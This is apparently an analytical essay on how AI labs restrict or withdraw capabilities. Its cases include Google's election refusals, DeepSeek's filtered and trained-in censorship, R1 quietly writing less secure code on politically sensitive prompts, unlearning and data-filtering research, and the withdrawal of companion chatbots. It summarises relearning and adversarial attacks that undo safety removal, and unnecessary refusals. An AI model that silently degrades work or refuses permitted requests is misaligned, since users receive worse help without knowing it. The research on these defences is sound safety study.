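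Six days before the election, people noticed that AI Mode named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but, when they asked about 2020, sent them to the Federal Election Commission. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, reproduces several of these replies. The Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden the same day, as Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, reported. AI Mode also gave the answer to people outside the United States. A journalist in Britain got Biden's name until she made her connection appear to come from America, according to Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*

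Google said that it checks answers about recent elections against news reports or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. It said there was a "technical gap" for the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races. By the next day AI Mode was naming Biden.

I find Google's explanation plausible, because a company trying to please Trump would have had little reason to withhold the 2022 Senate results as well. But as Molloy points out, nobody outside Google can check it. The same refusal was easier to defend in 2024, when Gemini refused to give any election result. Once Google answered for 2016 and 2024, some users thought the missing year was left out for political reasons. A company that narrows a block has to get the exceptions right, because users may think its mistakes are deliberate.

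OpenAI had never imposed a comparable block on ChatGPT. For the midterms it used the same two data suppliers as Google and added links to official sources, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). It restricts how people may use political content rather than blocking the subject. A campaign may use ChatGPT to translate a document or draft an internal briefing, but not to produce mass messaging for or against a candidate. Anthropic showed a banner that sent voters to Democracy Works. Bernard notes that both companies count refusals to discuss some political topics against a model when they measure its bias, so they had another reason not to copy Google's earlier approach.

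Letting chatbots answer election questions meant accepting errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. On the eve of the vote, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were recommending candidates.

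States United's *AI and Elections* collected about 900 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds, the second in early 2026, and found that the chatbots also referred voters to official sources inconsistently. Both companies have since added official voting data, so their later answers may have been better. But a referral only protects voters if the chatbot makes it every time, and Gemini almost always did so in 2024, when it refused election questions outright.

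### Two layers in DeepSeek

Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek restricts political subjects in two places. The first is a filter on its hosted service. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* describes an audit from early 2025 in which researchers sent 646 politically sensitive topics in Mandarin to the company's API and asked for a comment on each as a social issue in China. For some topics, the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

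DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and anyone who runs them on their own computers avoids that filter, but not the restrictions DeepSeek trained into the weights. For *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, censors. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of them. DeepSeek therefore probably added much of the restriction while training R1 itself, though the gap is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored.

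The refusals look like memorised responses. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a smaller version and found that in 96% of refusals the reasoning stopped as soon as it began. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Missing reasoning is therefore a good sign that a subject is restricted, but it rarely causes a refusal by itself.

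DeepSeek refuses few questions overall. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that it refused 2.5% of questions in English and 2.7% in Chinese from July to September 2025. The refusals were concentrated in a few subjects, and the averages also cover many social issues that the Chinese government has no reason to suppress.

| System | Topics with the most refusals |
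|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in English | Freedom of speech in China; liberalism in China; political persecution of intellectuals |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | Political persecution of intellectuals; suffering under communist rule; China's anti-graft purge |
| GPT-5 | Political animosity; political discourse; political issues |
| A system built to imitate ChatGPT | China's anti-graft purge; the one-child policy; suffering under communist rule |

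In the last row, a system based on an American chatbot also refused questions about Chinese history, perhaps because they involve violence, so a refusal on one of these topics isn't enough to establish political censorship. Comparing refusal rates for political figures from different countries gives clearer evidence. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from elsewhere. But some of the replies that the researchers counted as refusals only said that the model didn't know who the person was.

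### Retraining the open weights

Outside developers can try to remove the trained restriction. In early 2025, Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original censored and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the retrained model reasoned about as well as the original.

But Perplexity had apparently made the refusals much less likely without removing what produced them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* also tested a smaller version of Perplexity's model. It answered freely in its original form, but after the researchers compressed it by storing its weights less precisely, it again gave refusals in line with Chinese government policy. People often compress models this way to run them on cheaper hardware, so a developer who checks only the uncompressed model could miss these refusals.

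### Less secure code

A trained restriction may also affect tasks that nobody meant to restrict. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike gave R1 programming tasks with and without details about who the code was for or where it would be used. It ran the open weights directly, so DeepSeek's hosted filter could not have influenced the results.

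When the prompt contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of R1's programs had a serious vulnerability. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also often refused to write any code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, even though the programming task was harmless.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggested that training the model to respond negatively to certain subjects might have made it behave worse in other ways when those subjects came up. A more ordinary explanation is that any unusual detail in a prompt, political or not, might distract a model, or that the mention of a small minority organisation might lead it to imitate amateur websites. An industrial control system also differs from an ordinary program, so the Tibet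 example should be compared with a request for the same system in an uncontroversial place.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. CrowdStrike tried many phrases and highlighted some of the largest increases, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstate the real effect. The company also sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about AI-written code. Since the model's weights are public, other researchers can repeat the test, and I would trust a replication more if it came from a group that doesn't sell security products.

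Google's election block couldn't have caused this kind of damage, because it worked outside the model and didn't change the weights. A lab that trained its model to refuse emotional support would have to check for such damage. A programmer might ask for a booking system for a bereavement charity and get worse code because the prompt mentioned grief, with no refusal or notice to suggest that anything was wrong. Tests of over-refusal wouldn't detect the problem, because the model would still answer. The lab would need to give the model the same ordinary tasks with and without a mention of the withdrawn subject, and compare the quality of the work.

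## Removing a subject from the model itself: unlearning and filtered training data

DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid certain subjects, but R1 probably still contained a good deal of information about them, which would have helped Perplexity retrain it to discuss them. A lab that wants to remove a subject more thoroughly can try to produce a model that contains no information about it.

A model that refuses to explain how a virus spreads may give the same reply as a model that doesn't have the knowledge. But a determined user may get past the refusal with a clever prompt or a little retraining, while a user of the other model has to supply the missing knowledge.

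To test whether a model has lost its knowledge of a subject or only stopped showing it, researchers retrain the model on that subject and measure how quickly its scores recover. This is called a relearning attack. If the scores recover after a little training, the model probably still had the knowledge.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known method, representation misdirection, in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They also spent more than $200,000 on a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but experts removed any that were dangerous in themselves.

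The method has four steps:

1. The developer collects papers on the dangerous subject and some harmless text, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. A frozen copy of the model processes two prompts, one telling it that it is a novice at bioterrorism and one telling it that it is an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction that stands for ignorance.
3. Training pushes the model's activations in that direction whenever it processes the dangerous papers.
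4. The same training keeps its activations on the harmless text close to those of the frozen copy.

Training therefore minimises:

total error = (distance from the "novice" activations on dangerous text) + α × (distance from the original activations on harmless text)

A larger α protects the model's other abilities more strongly. Later researchers usually test a version called RMU, which pushes the activations in a random direction instead. Both versions take little compute. Li and colleagues adjusted only three of the model's layers and tried at most 1,000 batches of text.

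The researchers removed biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Guessing gets 25% on each of these tests, so the last column shows how much of the score above 25% was lost.

| Test | Before | After | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology (WMDP) | 65.5% | 29.3% | 89% |
| Introductory virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | All |
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 2% |
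| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 4% |

On dangerous biology questions, the model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost (65.5 − 29.3) ÷ (65.5 − 25) = 89% of its above-chance accuracy. Its college biology score stayed almost the same, but a nursing student would have lost all help with basic virology. This loss barely affects the general score because virology is only one of the 57 subjects tested.

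Removing a subject does more damage to a neighbouring subject the more the two overlap. When Li and colleagues removed physics from the model, its maths score fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. When they removed law, its score on jurisprudence, which they had wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of this kind of damage to methods like RMU disturbing activations indiscriminately, including those that the two subjects share.

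The low biology score may also overstate how much knowledge unlearning removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model that knew no biology but was good at taking tests could beat Zephyr's 29.3%. Unlearning may have disrupted how Zephyr processes such questions as well as what it knows.

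Scrambling still offers some protection. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model answer a forbidden question. On a larger model, Yi-34B, the attack succeeded within 50 steps before unlearning, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. They tried only one question from each subject, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish a success rate.

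Retraining is a much more serious problem. Li and colleagues found that further training on cybersecurity text restored the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which also disrupts activations, and found that its protection quickly wore off when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles were not about biological threats, so the model must have kept the knowledge.

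Newer methods are harder to undo. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) reports that a standard method, NPO, cut a model's accuracy on the dangerous biology questions to 26%, but three rounds of retraining raised it to 51%. The paper's own method prevented this recovery. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reduced how much biology and cybersecurity knowledge a model regained.

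But an attacker can choose how to retrain, and a defence that resists one kind of retraining may fail against another. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods at different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Some methods slowed relearning at low rates, but none prevented it once the researchers had tried enough rates. The test came out before the two newer methods, so it doesn't show that they would fail.

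More robust unlearning also tends to reduce accuracy. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a finding that the methods best at resisting relearning left models with the lowest accuracy on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Unlearning may still be a useful addition to refusal training for a model that stays on a company's own servers, where outsiders can't change the weights, but it is a poor reason to consider a model's weights safe to publish.

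### Filtering the training data

A lab can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the subject out of the training data, but it then has to train a new model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, using a two-stage filter.

The first stage checked each document against a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest were flagged and passed to a classifier, and those it classified as harmless were also included. The researchers tried a strict version, which dropped every flagged document, and a milder one, which used the classifier in the last phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

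Such filters discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when this classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Precision that low would be a serious problem in a system that denied people access. It matters less in training, because a model that misses one harmless paper on cell division can learn the same thing from another.

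When the filtered models had to recall dangerous biology without a list of answers to compare, they scored about the same as guessing. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words and fragments of words) of text on biological threats, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning the subject. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps.

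O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering would stop a determined group. Anyone who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run thousands, so the main obstacle is getting enough good text. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, even if they had never learned the facts in it.

Filtering whole documents is crude, since an article about growing vegetables may contain one sentence about food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then either ignored those tokens during training or replaced them with a blank.

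For the researchers' largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, replacing the tokens worked best. The model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored near chance. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. To restore the lost medical knowledge, the researchers needed 13 times as much text as they did for a model treated with RMU.

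A model that knows little about a subject will still answer questions about it. The filtered models' answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct than an ordinary model's. One wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A lab that filtered out medicine would therefore also have to train the model to decline medical questions, or some users would get confident but false answers.

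After training on examples of refusals, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But filtered models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease. A lab that filtered out a subject could therefore have trouble teaching the model to make an exception for part of it, such as medical emergencies.

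### Steering a subject into removable weights

Filtering works only as well as the labels, because a model learns from any dangerous text that the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to reduce the effect of these misses. At each training step, a program computes a gradient, which is used to adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the text better. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some of these adjustments depending on the text, which lets a developer choose where in the network the model learns each subject.

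Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When an article was labelled as biology, training adjusted only the reserved weights.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
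4. For the remaining articles, training adjusted all the weights as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They compared the result with two filters. One dropped only biology articles, and the other also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives each loss as a share of training compute, so a loss of 38% means an ordinary model would have done equally well with 38% less compute.

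| Method | Loss in biology | Loss in medicine, chemistry and environment | Loss in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers are gains. The filtered models were trained with the same amount of compute on fewer subjects, so they learned more about history and geography. By these figures, the narrow filter seems to offer the best tradeoff, since masking removed only a little more biology and did much more damage to the neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the models at equal levels of skill in those subjects. At any given level, the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model, although it needed more training to reach that level.

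Masking and filtering were about equally hard to undo. Retraining on biology text restored the model's normal performance in biology after 13 million tokens for the unlearning method RMU, 85 million for the narrow filter, and 92 million for both the wide filter and masking.

The clearest advantage of masking is that it works even when some labels are missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish ability. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once training on the labelled stories had stored some Spanish in the reserved weights, training on the unlabelled ones mostly changed those weights too.

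Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues took this approach further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), with models of up to 5 billion weights. Their system, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. They restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and the subject was about as hard to restore with brief retraining. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, GRAM removed the subjects much better than filtering did.

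GRAM also changes what a lab can offer vetted users. After unlearning or filtering, turning off a classifier would not restore the removed material, so the lab has to keep a second model for these users, as Li and colleagues proposed. Rathi and Radford suggest that a lab could make this model fairly cheaply by training the missing material back into the filtered one.

With GRAM, the lab can run one model and switch on the virology module only for approved virologists. Roland and colleagues produced five combinations of subjects using about as much compute as one ordinary training run, whereas filtering would have needed five runs. The lab can offer this selective access only if it keeps the modules. If it deletes the virology module before publishing the weights, outside virologists lose that help too.

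The researchers don't yet know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, or hold in models as large as commercial ones.

### Whether emotional support could be removed

Researchers do not seem to have tried to remove emotional support from a language model, but experiments on other subjects suggest that it would be much harder than removing virology.

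O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge from broad tendencies. A model learns how to alter a virus from a small set of specialised papers, and a filter can find them. A tendency such as writing insults doesn't depend on any particular facts. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford point out that the words in the removed passages still appear in other contexts in the training data.

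Emotional support seems closer to the second kind. People console each other in novels, letters, film scripts, sermons and replies on gardening forums. A model could learn from any of these that a widower may want to talk about his wife rather than hear a list of tips.

The methods seem able to remove skills as well as facts, since experiments removed both Spanish and Lisp fairly cleanly. But Spanish text and Lisp code are easy to recognise from almost any line. Success probably depends on whether a skill has its own distinct set of texts, which comforting people does not have.

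Another experiment by Roland and colleagues is closer to the case of emotional support. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove topics such as deadlines and aliens. Even with perfect filtering, the models predicted stories on the missing topics as well as an ordinary model did 78% of the way through its training. For GRAM, the figure was 77%. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, the filtered models did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with about 5% of the compute.

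The two experiments used different models and slightly different measures, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. The gap is still large, because a model trained without any deadline stories has plenty of stories in its training data about children who worry, hurry and get help from a friend. It can assemble a deadline story from those parts, and it could probably assemble a consoling reply in the same way.

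Support also relies heavily on facts the user supplies, and a filtered model can still use them. For example, someone who wants comfort after a divorce describes what happened.

A lab could keep some of what a therapist knows out of a model by filtering its training data. Diagnostic criteria, treatment manuals and guides to psychiatric drugs are specialised texts, so a filter could find most of them. This might look like a good way to comply with the Illinois law, which restricts diagnosis and treatment.

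Filtering could be worse than leaving the model alone, because it would remove the knowledge that makes support safer but leave most of the ability to sound supportive. Someone who had felt empty for two months might get a warm reply from a model that no longer recognised the signs of depression. Someone who planned to stop taking a sedative might get encouragement and no warning. The psychology student would lose help with her essay, and clinicians with their paperwork.

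A much wider filter could target comforting itself by dropping every passage in which one person consoles another. This would remove passages from a great deal of fiction and ordinary conversation, which the model needs for its other uses. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an unwanted ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from wanted ones when they overlap heavily.

This pessimism may be mistaken. In Roland and colleagues' tests, the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew, because larger models learn more that is specific to each subject. The story models were tiny, so most of what they learned may have been basic English. Gradient routing might also collect unlabelled comforting passages in the reserved weights, as it did with unlabelled Spanish. But a filter would constantly miss comforting passages, and Rathi and Radford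 warn that very capable models might learn a subject from even the few examples that slip through.

An experiment could test whether emotional support can be removed without harming a model's other writing. Researchers could label counselling transcripts and support forum posts, train a model so that what it learns from them is confined to a removable module, and then switch the module off. People could talk to the versions with and without the module, not knowing which was which, and rate how comforting each was. Other raters could judge each version's short stories and condolence letters. If the comfort disappeared and the stories stayed good, emotional support would be more separable than it looks. Measuring only how well the model predicts counselling transcripts wouldn't be enough, because a model that predicts them badly can still comfort people.

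## Companion chat withdrawn: Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4o

Emotional support may be too entangled with a model's other abilities to remove from its weights, but a company can still stop people from using a chatbot as a companion. Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI have each withdrawn something people relied on for company. Their users' reactions give some idea of what might happen if a lab withdrew emotional support from a general-purpose model.

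*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such changes from February 2023 to May 2026, including these three. Half were made at least partly for safety or regulatory reasons. It distinguishes access to a product from the ability to continue a relationship with it, because a company can leave an app running but remove what people used it for.

### Replika's erotic roleplay

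Replika gives each user an AI companion, which some treat as a friend and others as a partner. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic roleplay under regulatory pressure and without warning. Users kept their companions and could still talk to them about anything else, so this came close to withdrawing a single use.

Many users felt that they had lost much more. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that people described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". The new restrictions may have affected ordinary replies too, or a companion that suddenly rejected an advance may have seemed like a stranger even though its everyday replies hadn't changed. We can't tell which from the complaints. We would need to compare Replika's everyday replies from before and after the change.

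Researchers led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that the removal could make users feel their companion was no longer the same one, mourn it and suffer worse mental health, according to Do and colleagues. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* reported on a smaller study that collected written answers from 29 people who used Replika as a romantic partner, some of whom described emotional breakdowns after the change. Because the participants were willing to write at length about loving a chatbot, their answers are good evidence of how attached someone can become, but not of how a typical user reacted.

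Replika later restored erotic roleplay for some users. But long-time users found the new version tamer and worse at responding to some advances, according to the website Sex and Psychology.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to more than 10 million user-created characters. On October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then began cutting them off completely in late November.

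Teenagers could still read their old chats and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that they could also make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

The company had already tried restricting romantic and mature content for teenagers. Ending open-ended chat was simpler to enforce, because no classifier had to judge what each message was about. But teenagers writing fantasy adventures with a character lost access along with those confiding in one. Researchers writing in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) argued that the ban had also ended young people's creative and playful experiments. Some users whose accounts appear in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) supported stronger protection for minors but objected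 to total restrictions that treated sexual content as the main reason teenagers used these apps.

The difficult part was identifying the teenagers. According to PiunikaWeb, Character.AI predicts users' ages and moves anyone it thinks is under 18 to the restricted version. An adult moved by mistake can submit a selfie to an outside company, Persona, and may have to show government ID if the selfie is inconclusive. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* feared hackers and left a companion platform rather than submit the face scan it asked for.

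Age checks can also wrongly let children stay. When Character.AI announced the ban, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages, and the campaign group ParentsTogether complained that enforcement was unclear. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, says that signing up with a false age is easy and that young people still get access, though its evidence is anecdotal.

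The number of people affected is uncertain. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that less than 10% of about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That would be fewer than 2 million, but it leaves out the children an age check has to find, who lied about their age.

Some teenagers were very upset. One wrote on Reddit about crying for days, and another mourned the memories tied to the characters, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. Teenagers who didn't mind had little reason to post about it, so we can't tell from these messages how common such reactions were.

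Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is a better guide to young people in general. The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 for it in March 2026, four months after the ban. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. They made up almost a third of all the children surveyed. Among AI users, the share was 45% for those who felt lonely at least sometimes and 31% for the rest. Children most often named ChatGPT as the AI they used most.

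The survey was the first in a series, so it can't show whether the ban changed any of these figures, and some of the conversations may have taken place before the ban. But Character.AI's ban closed only one of many places where a child could talk to a chatbot about a problem.

### New York's limits by age

New York has since passed a law that bars companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18, the Associated Press reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person, has emotions or opinions, or has an actual relationship with the child. The law also bans flattery, sexually explicit material, and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour.

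Character.AI ended the conversations, whereas New York restricts how a chatbot behaves in them. Under New York's restrictions, a 14-year-old could still ask how to make up with a friend, but the chatbot couldn't claim to be a friend. OpenAI takes a similar approach in ChatGPT for Teens.

The rules preserve more related kinds of help than a ban on chat, but they are harder to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, if a chatbot tells a girl that her poem is wonderful, a regulator might consider it flattery even if her teacher might call it encouragement.

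Because the limits apply only to minors, a company that wants to keep these features for adults has to work out who is a child. Like Character.AI, it would risk restricting some adults and missing some teenagers. It could avoid both errors by dropping the features for everyone, but adults who value them would then lose them under a law meant for children. Adults could also lose the features because of the law's penalties, since a suit by the state's attorney general could lead to damages, destruction of data or the shutdown of the chatbot.

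### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI withdrew a whole model, rather than a single feature or one age group's access. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after users protested. It later acknowledged that some of them had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. On February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, it retired the model from ChatGPT for good, though some customised versions got an extension.

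Companion chat remained possible after both removals, because people could talk to GPT-5 about the same problems. They lost a particular conversational manner, and some of that loss was deliberate. OpenAI listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and it later routed some emotional conversations away from the restored GPT-4o.

Four days after the retirement, OpenAI also stopped offering developers the version of GPT-4o that received the same updates as ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version it offers dates from November 2024, so even a user who can write software can't return to the later model.

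Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by theme. People wanted to keep GPT-4o because of what had developed over months of use, and also because they thought the replacement was inadequate or OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. Some were angry about how OpenAI had handled the change, for instance by asking GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

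A hashtag demanding a model's return attracts people who want it back, so the posts don't measure how many users minded the withdrawal. Even if each post came from a different person, the posters would be fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in October 2025. Many others may have cared without posting.

Some users complained about the new model's performance rather than the loss of a companion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes early comments from a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond and an English speaker who found that the new model reasoned poorly and contradicted itself.

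Users also called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. If that is right, a lab could keep a model equally empathetic and still upset people who were used to a different tone.

### Distress in seven million Reddit posts

Do and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure these reactions. For 19 of their 30 changes, they collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities about the affected products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They then used existing classifiers, which rely on words and short phrases, to estimate how many posts each day expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

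The researchers then compared the days after each change with the earlier trend. They also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for events that might have upset everyone. They tested whether reactions were worse when a change cut off or severely restricted a way of relating to the companion, and when the company gave no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

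| Expressed in posts | Immediate rise in odds after an average change | Extra rise if the change cut off a way of relating | Extra rise if there was no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | 5.8% | 12.3% | No clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11.5% | 45.6% | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | 35.2% | 49.2% |
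| Depression | No clear change | 9.7% | 7.7% |

These are changes in odds, so they can sound larger than they are. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an average change, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%.

The estimates are also imprecise. The plausible range for the average rise runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 25%, and the range for the extra 45.6% runs from 10% to 91%. Do and colleagues selected most of the changes because they had provoked visible complaints, which makes the average look worse than it would for product changes in general. A classifier that works from words might also mistake mourning for danger, since people often describe a lost companion as dead or killed.

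After changes that cut off a way of relating to a chatbot, users' grief-related language was more positive in tone. This doesn't quite fit with the rise in distress, although affectionate farewells could explain the more positive tone.

Several of the increases faded within the two weeks. For example, the extra loneliness after changes without practical help fell by about 4% a day in odds. People may have recovered, or the most upset users may have left the product and stopped posting in its community.

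The study suggests that withdrawing companionship can cause distress, and that a narrow change can hurt people if it removes what they valued. It can't show how many people were harmed, or whether they would have been better off if the companion had remained available.

### Planning an ending

Therapists usually prepare clients for the end of treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) propose that developers of AI mental health tools similarly prepare users before shutting a tool down or changing it so much that it no longer feels like the same one.

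Under their proposal, the company would tell people when they sign up that the service may end. Once it had set a date, it would give them notice well in advance and repeatedly remind them how much time was left. Meanwhile, the tool would gradually reply less often and teach people to cope without it.

In the last step, the handover, users could download their conversations, a short summary of the skills they had practised, and a coping and crisis plan. They would also get a list of local services, such as low-cost clinics and support groups. People at high risk, including anyone with suicidal thoughts, would get a longer taper and earlier referral, with human oversight where possible. If a company had to stop suddenly, the tool would at least explain why, acknowledge the person's distress and review what they had achieved.

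None of the three companies came close to this. Replika gave no notice and no practical help. Character.AI gave four weeks' notice and set a daily limit of two hours, but its co-founder had said the average user spent about two hours a day on the platform, so the limit may hardly have reduced a typical teenager's use. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice in February 2026, which was an improvement on the previous August, and users had already learned from that earlier removal that GPT-4o might not last.

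Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown that planning for the end of support makes these tools more effective. Telling people at the start that support is temporary might stop them from engaging with it, although fixed-length therapies have lower dropout rates than open-ended ones. Kelly and colleagues would prefer that people keep some form of access rather than lose it, however well the ending is planned.

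Some evidence supports individual parts of the plan. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before a conversation with an AI ended, especially if they were strongly attached. In their own Reddit data, a lack of practical help made a clear difference to the immediate reaction, but poor communication did not. However, only 8 of the 30 changes came with such help, and the companies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

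Exported conversations could also make it harder for users to let go. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a user who kept feeding old chats and letters into a chatbot to bring a companion back, failed each time, and called it an addiction. People who believed they could reverse a loss tended to keep trying, while those who considered it final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. OpenAI may therefore have made GPT-4o's retirement harder to accept by bringing the model back in August after users protested, which gave them reason to think protesting could work again.

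A lab that withdrew emotional support from a general-purpose model would also have to find the people who relied on it. A user might ask ChatGPT for recipes every day and talk about her dead husband once a week. To taper only the conversations about her husband, the lab would need the same kind of classifier it would need to block them. It could avoid this by announcing the change to everyone. But a taper also prolongs the use, which is hard to justify if the lab is withdrawing it because it thinks people are in danger.

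### Where the users went

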